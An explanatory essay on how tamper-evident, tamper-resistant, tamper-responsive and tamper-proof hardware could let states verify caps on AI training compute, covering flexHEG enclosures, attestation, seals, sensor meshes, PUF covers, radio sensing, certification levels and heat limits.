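# Tamper-evident and tamper-proof hardware for AI agreements between states: what inspections can and cannot assure

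## AI chips, data centres and who might tamper with them

Tamper-evident and tamper-proof hardware both protect a device from the people who hold it. Interference with tamper-evident hardware leaves marks that a later inspection can find. Tamper-proof hardware should defeat a stated class of attacker even if nobody inspects it. Researchers in AI governance study the distinction because states that agree to limit AI development may have to monitor chips that a rival owns, in buildings that the rival guards.

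Suppose the United States and China agree not to train any AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what it is computing, and even a person standing beside a running server learns almost nothing about the work inside it. So each country attaches monitoring devices to the other's chips. These devices stay for years in the monitored country's data centres, where the monitoring country cannot control who has access to them. Each government therefore has to decide how far to trust readings from equipment that the other could have opened.

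The party that owns or houses the chips is the host. The party that checks on it is the inspector, which could also be an international body. Under a mutual cap each state is both. (Some writers call the two roles prover and verifier.)

### Accelerators and data centres

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, built to do the enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions that AI models require, many at a time. A data centre is the building that supplies them with power, cooling and network connections. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes one common unit, Nvidia's NVL72 rack, which holds 72 accelerators in liquid-cooled trays, four to a tray, and nine switches that let every accelerator in the rack exchange data with every other. Network cards link the rack to its neighbours. A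 separate network connects it to the internet and file storage, and a third lets staff monitor the physical state of the machines. Monitoring equipment could be installed on any of these connections, but data could bypass it through a connection the inspector does not know about.

Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators working together for weeks. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips over 54 days. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model over 56 days on 2,048 H800s, a version with slower links between chips that complied with American export controls. Meta's run used about 864,000 chip-days and DeepSeek's about 115,000. Both runs date from 2024, and Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that the world's installed Nvidia computing power was growing about 2.3-fold a year, so the largest training runs have grown since. The DeepSeek figure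 is more troubling for an inspector, because 2,048 chips would fill only 29 NVL72 racks, a small part of a modern data centre.

The Llama run was also interrupted 466 times in those 54 days, more than eight times a day, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware issues. Technicians at such a site therefore have good reason to open racks and swap parts all the time. Any seal or enclosure has to withstand this routine work, and a host that wants to hide a few chips from inspectors can plausibly blame their absence on repairs.

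### What a monitoring device records

The most fully worked-out proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. ARIA, a British research-funding agency, commissioned a three-part study of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each accelerator, or a group of them, in an enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the accelerator and the rest of the world. It can read all the data and instructions that pass in either direction, and some of the accelerator's internal state. From these it can work out how much computation a job has used, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

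A training run uses thousands of accelerators, so the guarantee processors would exchange authenticated messages and combine their counts. The inspector would receive only the result, for instance that training a model took fewer FLOP than a stated cap. The host would keep the exact total, the training data and the model's design private. Petrie and colleagues think the same system could support the broader claim that a given set of devices has never trained any model above the cap. This claim would cover only those devices, and no enclosure solves the separate problem of chips the host never declared.

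A network tap records less about each chip and is easier to install. It copies the traffic on a cable, either inside the data centre or at its boundary. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can retrofit taps to any AI data centre. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft from June 2026, describes a design in which the host keeps the data and the inspector receives only signed hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the host must feed the matching data into a secure computer on the host's premises. The computer then releases an answer in a format that both sides agreed beforehand.

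Either way, the inspector is usually somewhere else and needs a reason to believe what arrives. That is the job of attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity and the code it is running. In its usual form it works like this:

1. The device holds a private key, a secret number that should never leave it. The inspector has the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them.
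2. The inspector sends the device a fresh random number.
3. The device computes a hash of its own code and signs the hash and the random number together with the private key.
4. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the code both sides approved. The random number rules out an old answer played back.

Google already uses on-chip mechanisms to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

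Google, though, is checking its own chips in its own buildings. Under a treaty, the state hosting the chips has physical access to them and is also the party suspected of cheating, which makes a signature weaker evidence. A valid signature proves that something holding the private key produced the statement. A host that extracted the key could sign any statement on an ordinary computer. It could also leave the key alone and interfere with what the device measures, or reset its counter, so that the device puts a valid signature on a false number. CNAS concedes that designers of the commercial versions do not typically plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access. The signatures are therefore reliable only if nobody has got inside the device, and the host has unlimited time alone with it.

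### Covert and overt adversaries

How much protection the box needs depends on what the host is prepared to do. CNAS distinguishes three settings, minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. In the plain sense of the words, a minimally adversarial host makes little effort to defeat the device. A covert adversary will cheat, but only if it expects not to be caught. An overt adversary is willing to break the rules in full view. ("Adversary" is the convention of computer security for anyone who tries to get round a mechanism, and implies nothing about wider relations between the parties.)

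The covert case has a simple arithmetic, which *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Let *p* be the probability that the inspector detects the cheating, *C* the cost to the cheat of being caught, and *G* what it expects to gain. Cheating is a bad bet whenever

*p* × *C* > *G*.

If exposure would harm a state five times as much as a secret training run would benefit it, any chance of detection above one in five should be enough to deter it, so the inspector does not have to make cheating impossible. The inspector also gets many chances to catch a covert attacker, who loses the first time anyone notices, whereas an overt attacker can keep trying after it fails. Several imperfect checks used together can therefore substitute for one perfect barrier.

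Deterrence can fail for two reasons. The first is that *G* may be too large. Petrie and colleagues describe a worry that AI could speed up its own development and give the leading state a massive advantage over its rivals. A government that believed this might value one secret run more than any penalty the other side could impose, and once *G* exceeds *C*, even certain detection does not deter. The second is that the inspector may be unsure what it has found. A mismatched hash may point to cheating, but it may also come from a stray bit flip or a fault in the checking software. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* treats this as a serious gap, because a host that can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction has less to fear, while the agreement will soon collapse if the inspector treats every malfunction as a violation. The draft proposes testing the system beforehand for its typical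 false alarms and agreeing on steps of closer investigation that end in a finding of either error or malice.

The inequality does not constrain an overt adversary, which intends its tampering to be seen. The inspector would learn nothing new from marks on a seal. CNAS therefore suggests tamper-evidence as a feasible next step, possibly sufficient where occasional physical inspections can take place. Its longer-term aim is full tamper-proofing, which would make inspections less necessary.

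### Who attacks, in each use of the device

The same sealed processor could serve quite different purposes, and the attacker changes with the purpose. Petrie and Aarne work through four.

| Use | Attacker | Scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight: a government checks AI developers under its own law | The developer, covertly | A small number of trusted employees |
| Treaty verification: states check one another's compliance | The host state, covertly | Possibly hundreds of specialists |
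| Treaty enforcement: the device itself blocks forbidden uses | The host state, covertly or overtly | Possibly thousands of experts, if overt |
| Protection of AI systems: the device guards models and data against theft | Outside attackers or rogue employees | A single compromised device may be enough |

They expect a company to involve only a few trusted people in tampering, for fear of whistleblowers. But in their own example, Volkswagen, dozens of employees helped with the modifications that let the firm's cars pass emissions tests they should have failed. The assumption that so few would be involved therefore seems optimistic, even for domestic oversight.

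In treaty verification, states are covert adversaries almost by definition, since a state that broke the treaty openly would leave nothing to verify. Besides numbers, they differ from companies in that they may help design and manufacture the device, and could plant a weakness in it years before the first inspection. When the device is used for enforcement, a state's aim shifts from hiding its tampering to disabling the device. A state that has decided to leave a treaty wants to regain full use of its accelerators, perhaps thousands or millions of them, so its success depends on how cheaply and reliably it can repeat the same modification. Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure to respond to tampering in this case by permanently disabling the accelerator. They think tamper-evidence is sufficient for verification.

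In the last use, the host is the defender and the device serves its interests. But the host also has reason to distrust a device that the inspector attaches to its chips. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might build a hidden weakness into the device to sabotage the other side's accelerators, either all at once or through small errors that slow down research. They compare this with Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges.

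Their standard for all four uses is that the drawbacks of cheating should outweigh the gains for most actors in most circumstances. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for imperfect verification that still made violations less worthwhile. The convention is a poor precedent because it has no inspection regime, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it. The standard is reasonable, but it needs better support.

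### Verification work in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no reported agreement between Washington and Beijing provides for inspections of AI chips. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported for the Associated Press that the September summit in Washington produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a plan for an AI dialogue in November. At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side has explained how that will work.

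The tools are not ready either. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang observe that existing rules based on training compute rely on self-reporting because there is no technical means of verifying training. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey dated 1 December, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would allow the data centres to restart. David disclaims expertise and refers readers first to an interview with Tom Milton on the 80,000 Hours podcast of 23 October, but the conclusion is consistent with what the tools' builders report.

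Perrigo (2026), in the August TIME article *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes the builders of these mechanisms as a small group of engineers. One firm, Amodo, is assembling a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200s, with network taps and a system that repeats samples of the computation to check whether the results agree. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* also describes the work of a startup, Lucid Computing, which has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster and invited others to attack the setup. A government-funded red team, whose task is to defeat the mechanisms, has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. The wider research community is larger. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on verifying AI development in May, which the research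 organisation FAR.AI recounts in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Demand has grown too. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

Much of the current effort would not help verify the cap in the example above. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, sees growing interest in checking that chips are used only for inference, which means running existing models. That could support a complete pause on training. A cap allows some training, so inspectors must establish how much computation each run used, which Lui considers technically harder.

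## What tamper-evident, tamper-resistant, tamper-responsive and tamper-proof mean

Inspectors checking a cap on AI training would rely on counts from devices that the host could have opened. Engineers use four similar terms to describe how such devices are protected, and writers on AI policy often use them interchangeably. The terms differ in what happens when someone attacks the device, how soon it happens, and who finds out.

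Weingart (2000), in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, compares a tamper-resistant device to a bank vault. Its walls make a break-in require time, skill or money, but they don't reveal one, so the owner may never know if the attacker hides the traces. On a chip, very small and complicated circuits can provide this resistance, but Weingart noted that universities were already acquiring the tools to work at that scale in 2000.

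A tamper-responsive device has sensors that detect an intrusion in progress and trigger a reaction, like a burglar alarm. In a bank, the alarm can sound a siren because guards are close by. In a rival's data centre, the guards work for the host, so the device has to act without help, for example by erasing its keys or disabling the accelerator.

*Tamper Evidence* (Smith, 2011) defines tamper-evident hardware by an irreversible physical change that a later audit can observe. Such hardware does not stop the attacker or react to the attack. Weingart's examples include white paint that bleeds red when scratched and a brittle case that cracks when someone tries to get in. The inspector learns of the attack days or months afterwards, and how useful that is depends on what the inspector's government can still do about it. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* describes couriers who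 carried secret keys on paper in containers that would show signs of opening. A spy could still copy the key, but an owner who saw the marks could discard it before using it. A state that discovers a rival's secret training run has no such easy remedy, because the rival already has the model.

"Tamper-proof" is a claim that the hardware's resistance and response are strong enough to make inspection unnecessary, not a fourth mechanism. Smith reports that marketing departments like the word, while engineers tend to regard it as "merely an aspiration". It is more than a sales term, since it has its own heading in ISO/IEC's *Physical Security Attacks, Mitigation Techniques and Security Requirements* (2015), a technical specification from the international standards bodies. But the claim means little without a specified attacker and budget. A box might withstand a technician with a week and borrowed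 tools, yet fail against a national laboratory with a year and a dozen spare boxes to practise on. The claim also needs a date, because attackers' tools improve. Weingart wants designers to repeat any such evaluation periodically.

One device can combine several of these protections. If a tamper-evident layer covers a tamper-resistant one, and breaking through both takes several days, a regular inspection may find the marks before the attacker has finished.

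### When a response succeeds

A tamper-responsive device has to win a race. Let *S* be the sensing time, from the attacker's first disturbance of anything the sensors measure until the device registers an attack. Let *R* be the response time, from that moment until the secret is gone or the chip is dead. Let *A* be the time the attacker needs, counted from the same first disturbance, to reach the secret or disable the rule. The response succeeds only if

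*S* + *R* < *A*.

As an illustration, if the sensors need 5 milliseconds and erasure takes 100, the device is safe from an attacker who needs a full second but not from one who needs 50 milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne put the reaction time of active sensors at around a millisecond, so the outcome depends mostly on *R* and *A*.

*R* is easy to underestimate because it ends only when the data are unreadable, which may be some time after the device cuts power to its memory. Anderson notes that ordinary computer memory can hold its contents for several seconds without power. Overwriting the memory avoids that delay but needs a power supply that survives the attack. Weingart considers physical destruction the only completely reliable way to erase data, and warns that some attacks are fast enough to disable the erasing circuit before it acts.

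*A* depends on where the barriers are. A steel case outside the sensors delays the attacker but doesn't lengthen *A*, because *A* starts only when the sensors detect the attack. The same steel between the sensors and the chip does lengthen it. The response needed also depends on the attacker's aim, so an enclosure can respond in time against one attacker and fail against another. Erasing the signing key is enough against a thief who wants the key. A state that wants its accelerators back may not care about the key, and then the device has to disable the accelerator before the attacker can disconnect the processor that enforces the rule.

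Designers can shorten *S* by making the sensors more sensitive, but this leads to more false alarms. Temperature causes the most trouble, according to Anderson, whose group has bought security modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived. A module that erases itself when it gets too cold may do so in an aircraft's hold. After a false alarm, a bank has to reload some keys. If the response destroys the chip, the host loses an accelerator with each false alarm, and a host that loses many will ask for less sensitive sensors.

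### Five hard cases

A numbered seal that nobody checks may meet Smith's definition, since breaking it causes an irreversible change that an audit could observe. But Weingart insists that tamper evidence works only where an audit policy exists and people follow it. In the deterrence inequality *p* × *C* > *G*, the probability of detection *p* falls to zero once the host realises that nobody checks the seal. "Tamper-evident" therefore describes a seal together with an inspection routine, which must include comparing the seal's number with a record that the host cannot alter.

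Checking the seal's number does not help if the host can copy the seal, because the marks of tampering are on the discarded original and the inspector is examining its replacement. Weingart reports several incidents of counterfeit holographic seals. One remedy is a surface that nobody can reproduce, such as aluminium treated so that a web of fine cracks forms at random. The inspector photographs the cracks at installation and compares the photograph with the seal at each visit. How well this works depends on the forger. Tamper evidence, like tamper-proofing, is therefore relative to an attacker and a budget, and a seal that would expose interference by a technician may not expose interference by a national laboratory.

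A broken seal shows that someone opened the device, but not why, so the inspector cannot tell from the seal whether the host was doing maintenance, as it claims. Anderson calls the maintenance engineer the difficult opponent for bank security modules, because the guard who accompanies the engineer cannot tell a repair from an attack. In early modules, opening the lid erased the keys, so staff had to reload them after every battery change. By about 2000, the better products kept the batteries and other serviceable parts outside a solid block that held the sensitive components, so nobody had a legitimate reason to cut into the block. The same separation would help in a data centre, where parts fail daily. The two states need to agree in advance on a rule for servicing whatever remains inside the seal. For example, the rule could require the host to give notice and let the inspector watch the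 repair, and treat a seal broken without notice as a violation.

A camera watching a rack is harder to classify. It causes no physical change in the rack, so it does not make the rack tamper-evident under Smith's definition, but an inspector can still review the recording later to see who opened what. The recording helps maintain continuity of knowledge, an inspectors' term for an unbroken record of what has happened to an item. If somebody watches the picture live and can cut the power, the camera becomes the sensor in a tamper-responsive system, and the timing condition must account for that person's reaction time. In either case, the camera also needs protection because it is in the host's building. An unexplained gap in the footage, like a seal broken during maintenance, may be innocent or may hide tampering.

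The last case is an enclosure whose own physical pattern generates its key. The device measures some property of the enclosure wall and computes the key from the result, so cutting the wall changes the measurement and the key is lost. Petrie and Aarne call this a mixture of tamper-evident and tamper-responsive. The secret disappears, as in a responsive device, though no alarm has to go off and no battery has to keep sensors running. The evidence reaches the inspector without a visit, because the device can no longer sign its reports. (A device that has simply broken down also stops signing, so silence still calls for an inspection.)

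This design is not tamper-proof by itself. Generating the key may take seconds, which Petrie and Aarne think is too slow to counter some attacks unless the enclosure also has active sensors. Losing the key stops the accelerator only if the accelerator needs something that only the key can decrypt, such as its firmware. Even then, they warn, one leaked copy of the firmware could unlock every device.

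### The certification levels, and the attackers they leave out

Buyers of security hardware usually ask for a certified security level. The main American standard is NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), known as FIPS 140-3. It covers cryptographic modules, which are devices that store keys and encrypt or sign with them. FIPS 140-3 takes its detailed requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, and both standards grade modules from level 1 to level 4. *Physical Security* (2024), a primer by the chipmaker AMD, summarises the physical requirements.

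| Level | Physical protection | Nearest term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating | None |
| 2 | Tamper-evident materials, and a covering that hides the internal workings | Tamper-evident |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that resists probing through its openings; sensors on removable covers and doors that trigger immediate erasure of keys; individually identifiable seals | Tamper-resistant, and responsive at the doors |
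| 4 | Detection and response over the whole enclosure; protection against abnormal operating conditions and deliberately induced faults | Tamper-responsive throughout |

Anderson describes a huge gap between levels 3 and 4, and says that experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack. The IBM engineers who devised the original scheme had proposed six levels. The American standard kept their first three and made their sixth its level 4, so many of the better commercial products ended up between levels 3 and 4, at what the industry calls level 3.5.

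No level is tamper-proof. NIST warns that conformance is not enough to ensure that a particular module is secure, and ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025), the current edition of the international standard, repeats the warning. NIST's stated aim is to make an attack cost more than it could gain. It lists hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of attackers, but not intelligence services, and its standard covers information that is sensitive but unclassified. Level 4 is still a serious barrier. In 1991 IBM sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations, and Anderson says that IBM designed its 4758 module, the first to reach level 4, to block funded organisations. Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale in April 2025 but could not say how well these would resist state-backed attackers.

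FIPS 140-3 also fits a treaty poorly in two ways, whatever the attacker's budget. First, it makes the module's operator responsible for ensuring that the protection is adequate, but under a treaty the operator is the host, the party under suspicion. Second, levels 3 and 4 require the module to respond to tampering by erasing keys. A level 4 certificate is therefore good evidence that keys are hard to steal, but weak evidence that a state could not remove the device and keep using the accelerator.

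A treaty that specified a security level would also have to specify the edition of the standard. FIPS 140-3 refers to the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790, which the 2025 edition has replaced. Certificates under the older American standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026, according to *What Is FIPS 140-3?*, a guide from the security vendor Entrust.

### How AI policy papers use the words

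CNAS has the strictest version of tamper evidence in the AI literature. It wants attempts at tampering to leave "indelible evidence", which would rule out any mark the host could clean off. Its tamper-proof enclosure is a housing that prevents anyone from modifying the chip without compromising the chip's operation. In engineers' terms, such a housing could be tamper-responsive, or it could be purely tamper-resistant if the makers bonded it so firmly to the chip that removing one ruined the other.

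The flexHEG reports use different words for largely the same enclosure. In Part I, Petrie and colleagues call it tamper-proof, but it works by detecting tampering and then wiping the secrets, and it can also blow microscopic fuses that leave the accelerator permanently inoperable. Part II, by Petrie and Aarne, calls this tamper-responsive. Part I requires an enclosure that could resist even highly motivated states, but according to Part II, states can probably compromise the best enclosures now available. "Tamper-proof" in Part I therefore describes a design goal rather than existing hardware.

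Other papers use these terms even more loosely. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "tamper-proof" module to guard the weights of AI models, the numbers that training produces, and describes the module as "tamper-resistant" in the same table. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has an entry for "tamper-evident chips" that includes seals, video surveillance and possibly remote attestation, so the chip itself might be ordinary. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) attributes "tamper-proof cameras" to five of the eight proposals it compares, but one of the five, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), refers to tamper-evident cameras.

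Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the right standard is "tamper-evident assurance" rather than absolute tamper-proofing, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites. This kind of assurance depends as much on the inspectors as on the hardware.

Loose wording also distorts estimates of when this hardware could be ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years, but that entry includes seals and cameras. CNAS's January 2024 estimate of 18 months to four years of work by leading firms covers both tamper-evident and tamper-proof hardware security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers tamper-proof devices much harder to build than tamper-evident ones. If so, a government that plans around the CNAS estimate could have its seals on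 time but wait years longer for an enclosure that needs no inspections.

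## How protective enclosures for AI accelerators work

Engineers have put secure enclosures around cryptographic modules for more than 20 years, and designs for AI accelerators use the same mechanisms. Most of the difficulty comes from the accelerators themselves. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, an early study of the flexHEG design, note that accelerators give off far more heat than cryptographic modules, may have more extensive or delicate connections, and can get hot enough to throw off the calibration of tamper sensors. They also fail frequently, and someone must then open the enclosure or do without the chip.

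### Seals and unique surface patterns

A seal can reveal tampering but does not respond to it. It spans a joint, such as the one between a rack's door and frame, and is damaged when the joint is opened. A random surface pattern, like that of the cracked aluminium described earlier, makes the seal hard to replace with a copy. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) also classes potting (filling a device with hard resin) and coatings as tamper evidence.

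Seals need no power and do not interfere with cooling or network traffic. But a seal protects only the joint it spans, so the walls must show damage too. Checking seals also takes time, because inspectors must compare each one with its record. A site with 16,384 accelerators would have about 228 racks of 72 to check, or 4,096 trays of four.

Petrie and Aarne think seals and round-the-clock cameras, which inspectors already use to monitor nuclear materials, would be fairly simple to adapt to data centres. They acknowledge that attackers can apparently get past some Cold War seals, but doubt that a host could defeat the seals on a large fraction of its accelerators unnoticed.

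### Conductive meshes

A conductive mesh turns the enclosure wall into a sensor. Fine metal tracks run back and forth across the wall, and a circuit inside the enclosure continuously monitors them. It can measure resistance, which changes when someone cuts or bridges a track, or capacitance, the ability of neighbouring tracks to hold charge, which also changes when someone distorts the material between them. If a reading crosses a set threshold, the circuit erases the device's secrets. The mesh therefore allows the device to respond to tampering, and a hole in the mesh is also evidence that tampering occurred.

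The measuring circuit must have power from the day the device leaves a trusted factory, including in transit and storage (Maringer and Hiller, 2025, *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*). This requires batteries, which shorten the device's life. Meshes are also hard to make. Staat and colleagues describe the production of IBM's modules as a series of intricate steps with intensive quality control. Nobody can reseal an opened mesh, so any repair inside it requires a new enclosure.

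A secure device needs more than a good sensor. Even a flawless sensor mesh is useless if the host can interfere with the circuit that reads it. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor criticize research on new ways to detect tampering for rarely discussing implementation errors or the security architecture around the sensor.

### Covers that generate a key

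A physically unclonable function, or PUF, converts tiny manufacturing variations into a number. Nobody can reproduce the variations on purpose, so the number is unique to the object. Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022), in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, describe a flexible envelope of this kind, 18.5 by 9 centimetres and about 0.3 millimetres thick, which wraps around a circuit board. It has two layers of 16 copper electrodes. Where the layers overlap they form small capacitors, whose exact values differ from one envelope to the next. The device uses them as follows:

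1. When the makers set up the device, a circuit inside the envelope measures 128 differences in capacitance.
2. It rounds each difference to one of a few levels and stores correction data, which will help later measurements land on the same levels.
3. It derives a key from the levels and encrypts the device's other keys with it. The device never stores the derived key permanently.
4. At each start the circuit measures the envelope again and rebuilds the key. If someone has damaged the envelope, the key comes out wrong and the other keys stay encrypted.

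A hole 0.3 millimetres wide destroys two electrodes, which removes 80 of the estimated 560 bits of randomness in the measurements.

The correction data is hard to get right. Garb and colleagues found that repeated readings of the same cover had a standard deviation of 129 units on their scale, while warming the cover from 20 to 60 °C moved some readings by up to 1,500 units, nearly 12 times as much. The correction has to compensate for that shift, or the device will stop working on a hot day, but a correction that large may also hide a small hole. Garb and colleagues propose a special error-correcting code that would leave an attacker who damages the cover with about 2^100 possibilities to try. Maringer and Hiller calculate that in one practical scenario, reaching 2^128 possibilities, a common standard for cryptographic keys, would require at least 459 capacitance measurements. The envelope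 provides 128, so a cover for an accelerator would probably need a larger or finer pattern.

Measuring the whole envelope takes 50 milliseconds, before any computation, so Maringer and Hiller's reference design adds a faster detection mechanism that works while the device is running. Once the device has rebuilt the key, it passes through ordinary wires and registers, so Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach them without first destroying the pattern.

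Reliability matters more in a data centre than in a single bank module. Designers aim for fewer than one wrong key per million starts, or per billion. If 16,384 enclosures each restarted once a day, a one-in-a-million error rate would produce about six wrong keys a year even without tampering.

### Radio sensing

Staat and colleagues propose filling a metal case with radio waves. A transmitter sends a signal, the waves bounce off everything in the case, and a receiver records the result as a fingerprint. Opening the lid, moving a cable or inserting an object changes the fingerprint. When a measurement differs too much from the stored fingerprint, the system raises an alarm and the computer deletes its confidential data. Over ten days, the prototype detected thin needles in a running server.

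A few antennas can cover a whole server, so this method is cheaper than a mesh and easier to retrofit. It also makes repairs easier, because a technician can open the case, close it again and record a new reference. But the system treats whatever is present during that recording as normal. If the host records the reference alone, the system will accept anything the host has added, so the inspector would need to be present or to approve the new reference in some other way.

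The system needs a case that reflects radio waves well, and a backup battery. Staat and colleagues treat even a brief loss of power as a loss of integrity, since someone could have altered the monitor while it was off. The radio signal covers some regions inside a complicated machine poorly, and fans and temperature changes alter it without tampering. An attacker might also try to manipulate the signal. A follow-up, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), adds adjustable reflecting surfaces inside the case to deal with these problems. Petrie and Aarne caution that the tests of the original prototype used only metallic probes.

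### Batteries, extra sensors and false alarms

Meshes and radio systems cannot detect tampering without power, so designers treat the loss of power as an attack. Under the interim report's design, the tamper response activates if both the external supply and the battery fail. The battery can sit outside the enclosure, which saves space and lets technicians replace it. This is safe only because disconnecting the battery triggers the response, so the host could lose an accelerator through a careless battery change.

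Petrie and Aarne would add sensors for radiation, laser light, abnormal voltage, temperature and the rate of temperature change. They suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot prevent it by disabling one. This would cause more false alarms, because any faulty sensor could set off the response. If each enclosure raised one false alarm a century, a site with 16,384 enclosures would have about 164 a year, or about one every two days. If each alarm permanently disabled an accelerator, the site would lose 1% of its chips every year.

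### Responses, from erased keys to dead chips

Erasing the keys is the mildest response, and the accelerator may still work afterwards. Someone has to notice the erasure, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal and that inspectors investigate any that stop sending it.

Permanently disabling the chip is harder. One option is to charge large capacitors during normal operation and discharge them into the chip when the sensors detect an attack. This suits retrofits because it requires no change to the chip. Another option is to build thousands or millions of antifuses into the chip. An antifuse is a microscopic switch that a high voltage closes permanently, and the chip would stop working once the antifuses closed. This requires a new chip design, and the interim report leaves open whether an attacker could repair the antifuses quickly by machine.

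Physically destroying an accelerator leaves the least doubt that it can't be used again. In tests that the engineer Mehmet presented at BSides Las Vegas in *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), small commercial explosives destroyed a GPU in some arrangements and failed in others. Operators would need trained staff, permits to store the explosives and approval to ship them. Few data centre owners would accept thousands of these devices in a building where technicians work every day.

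These responses all depend on a sensor detecting the attack in time. Petrie (2025) proposes avoiding this with thousands of small circuits spread through the chip, each of which shuts off essential logic unless it has recently received authorisation.

### Where to draw the boundary

An enclosure can surround a chip, a circuit board, a tray, a rack or a whole building. A small enclosure gives an attacker less surface to work on, and breaking into it gives access to only one accelerator. The maker can also add a chip-sized enclosure early in the supply chain, before anyone can divert the chip. Tampering inside it would probably require advanced laboratory equipment. But a small enclosure must fit the chip closely, so it takes longer to design and usually requires the manufacturer's help.

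It also leaves more data outside, where the host could read or alter them, so the device has to encrypt whatever crosses the wall. Petrie and Aarne estimate this burden for Nvidia's H100 by multiplying the traffic by 75 operations per byte and dividing by the chip's 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations per second. For the 900 gigabytes per second that an H100 can exchange with neighbouring accelerators:

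900 × 10^9 × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3%

The same method gives about 11% for traffic between the processor and its memory, and 0.5% for traffic to the wider network. A boundary that left the memory outside would therefore require much more encryption than one around a group of linked accelerators, which would need to encrypt only the traffic leaving the group. Dedicated circuits could handle this encryption without slowing the accelerator.

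Trays and racks come in standard sizes, so an enclosure for them is faster to design and deploy. But an attacker who opens a sealed rack gets 72 accelerators at once.

At the largest scale, the building is the enclosure. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that puts network taps on every data connection between a data centre and the outside world and leaves the accelerators unmodified. The design assumes that someone monitors the site well enough to rule out any other connection, a problem the paper does not try to solve. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on retrofits built from off-the-shelf parts, likewise requires guards, access controls and inspections, with seals and PUFs as additional layers.

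Boundaries can be nested. A sealed rack around sealed chips makes it harder to bring delicate tools close to the chips, even if the rack alone would not stop a capable attacker for long.

### Heat and cables

Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, and 72 of them give off more than 86 kilowatts. The heat has to cross the enclosure wall somewhere. For a flat wall, the temperature difference between the two sides is

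Δ*T* = *P* × *L* / (*k* × *A*)

where *P* is the power, *L* the wall's thickness, *k* the material's thermal conductivity and *A* the area the heat passes through. The interim report applies this to a chip of 820 square millimetres giving off 700 watts through two centimetres of copper. The difference is about 42 °C, so the chip would reach 62 °C if the outer face stayed at 20 °C. A B200 gives off more heat but has roughly twice the area, and the result is similar, about 37 °C.

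A thick copper wall is therefore possible, but the sensors are a problem. Polyimide, the insulating plastic in a flexible mesh, conducts heat thousands of times worse than copper. At the B200's heat output, a layer only a tenth of a millimetre thick would need a temperature difference of roughly 600 °C across it, so a mesh of the kind that protects bank modules cannot lie between the chip and its cooling plate. Petrie and Aarne conclude that a boundary there would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well, or else it must enclose the cooling plate too.

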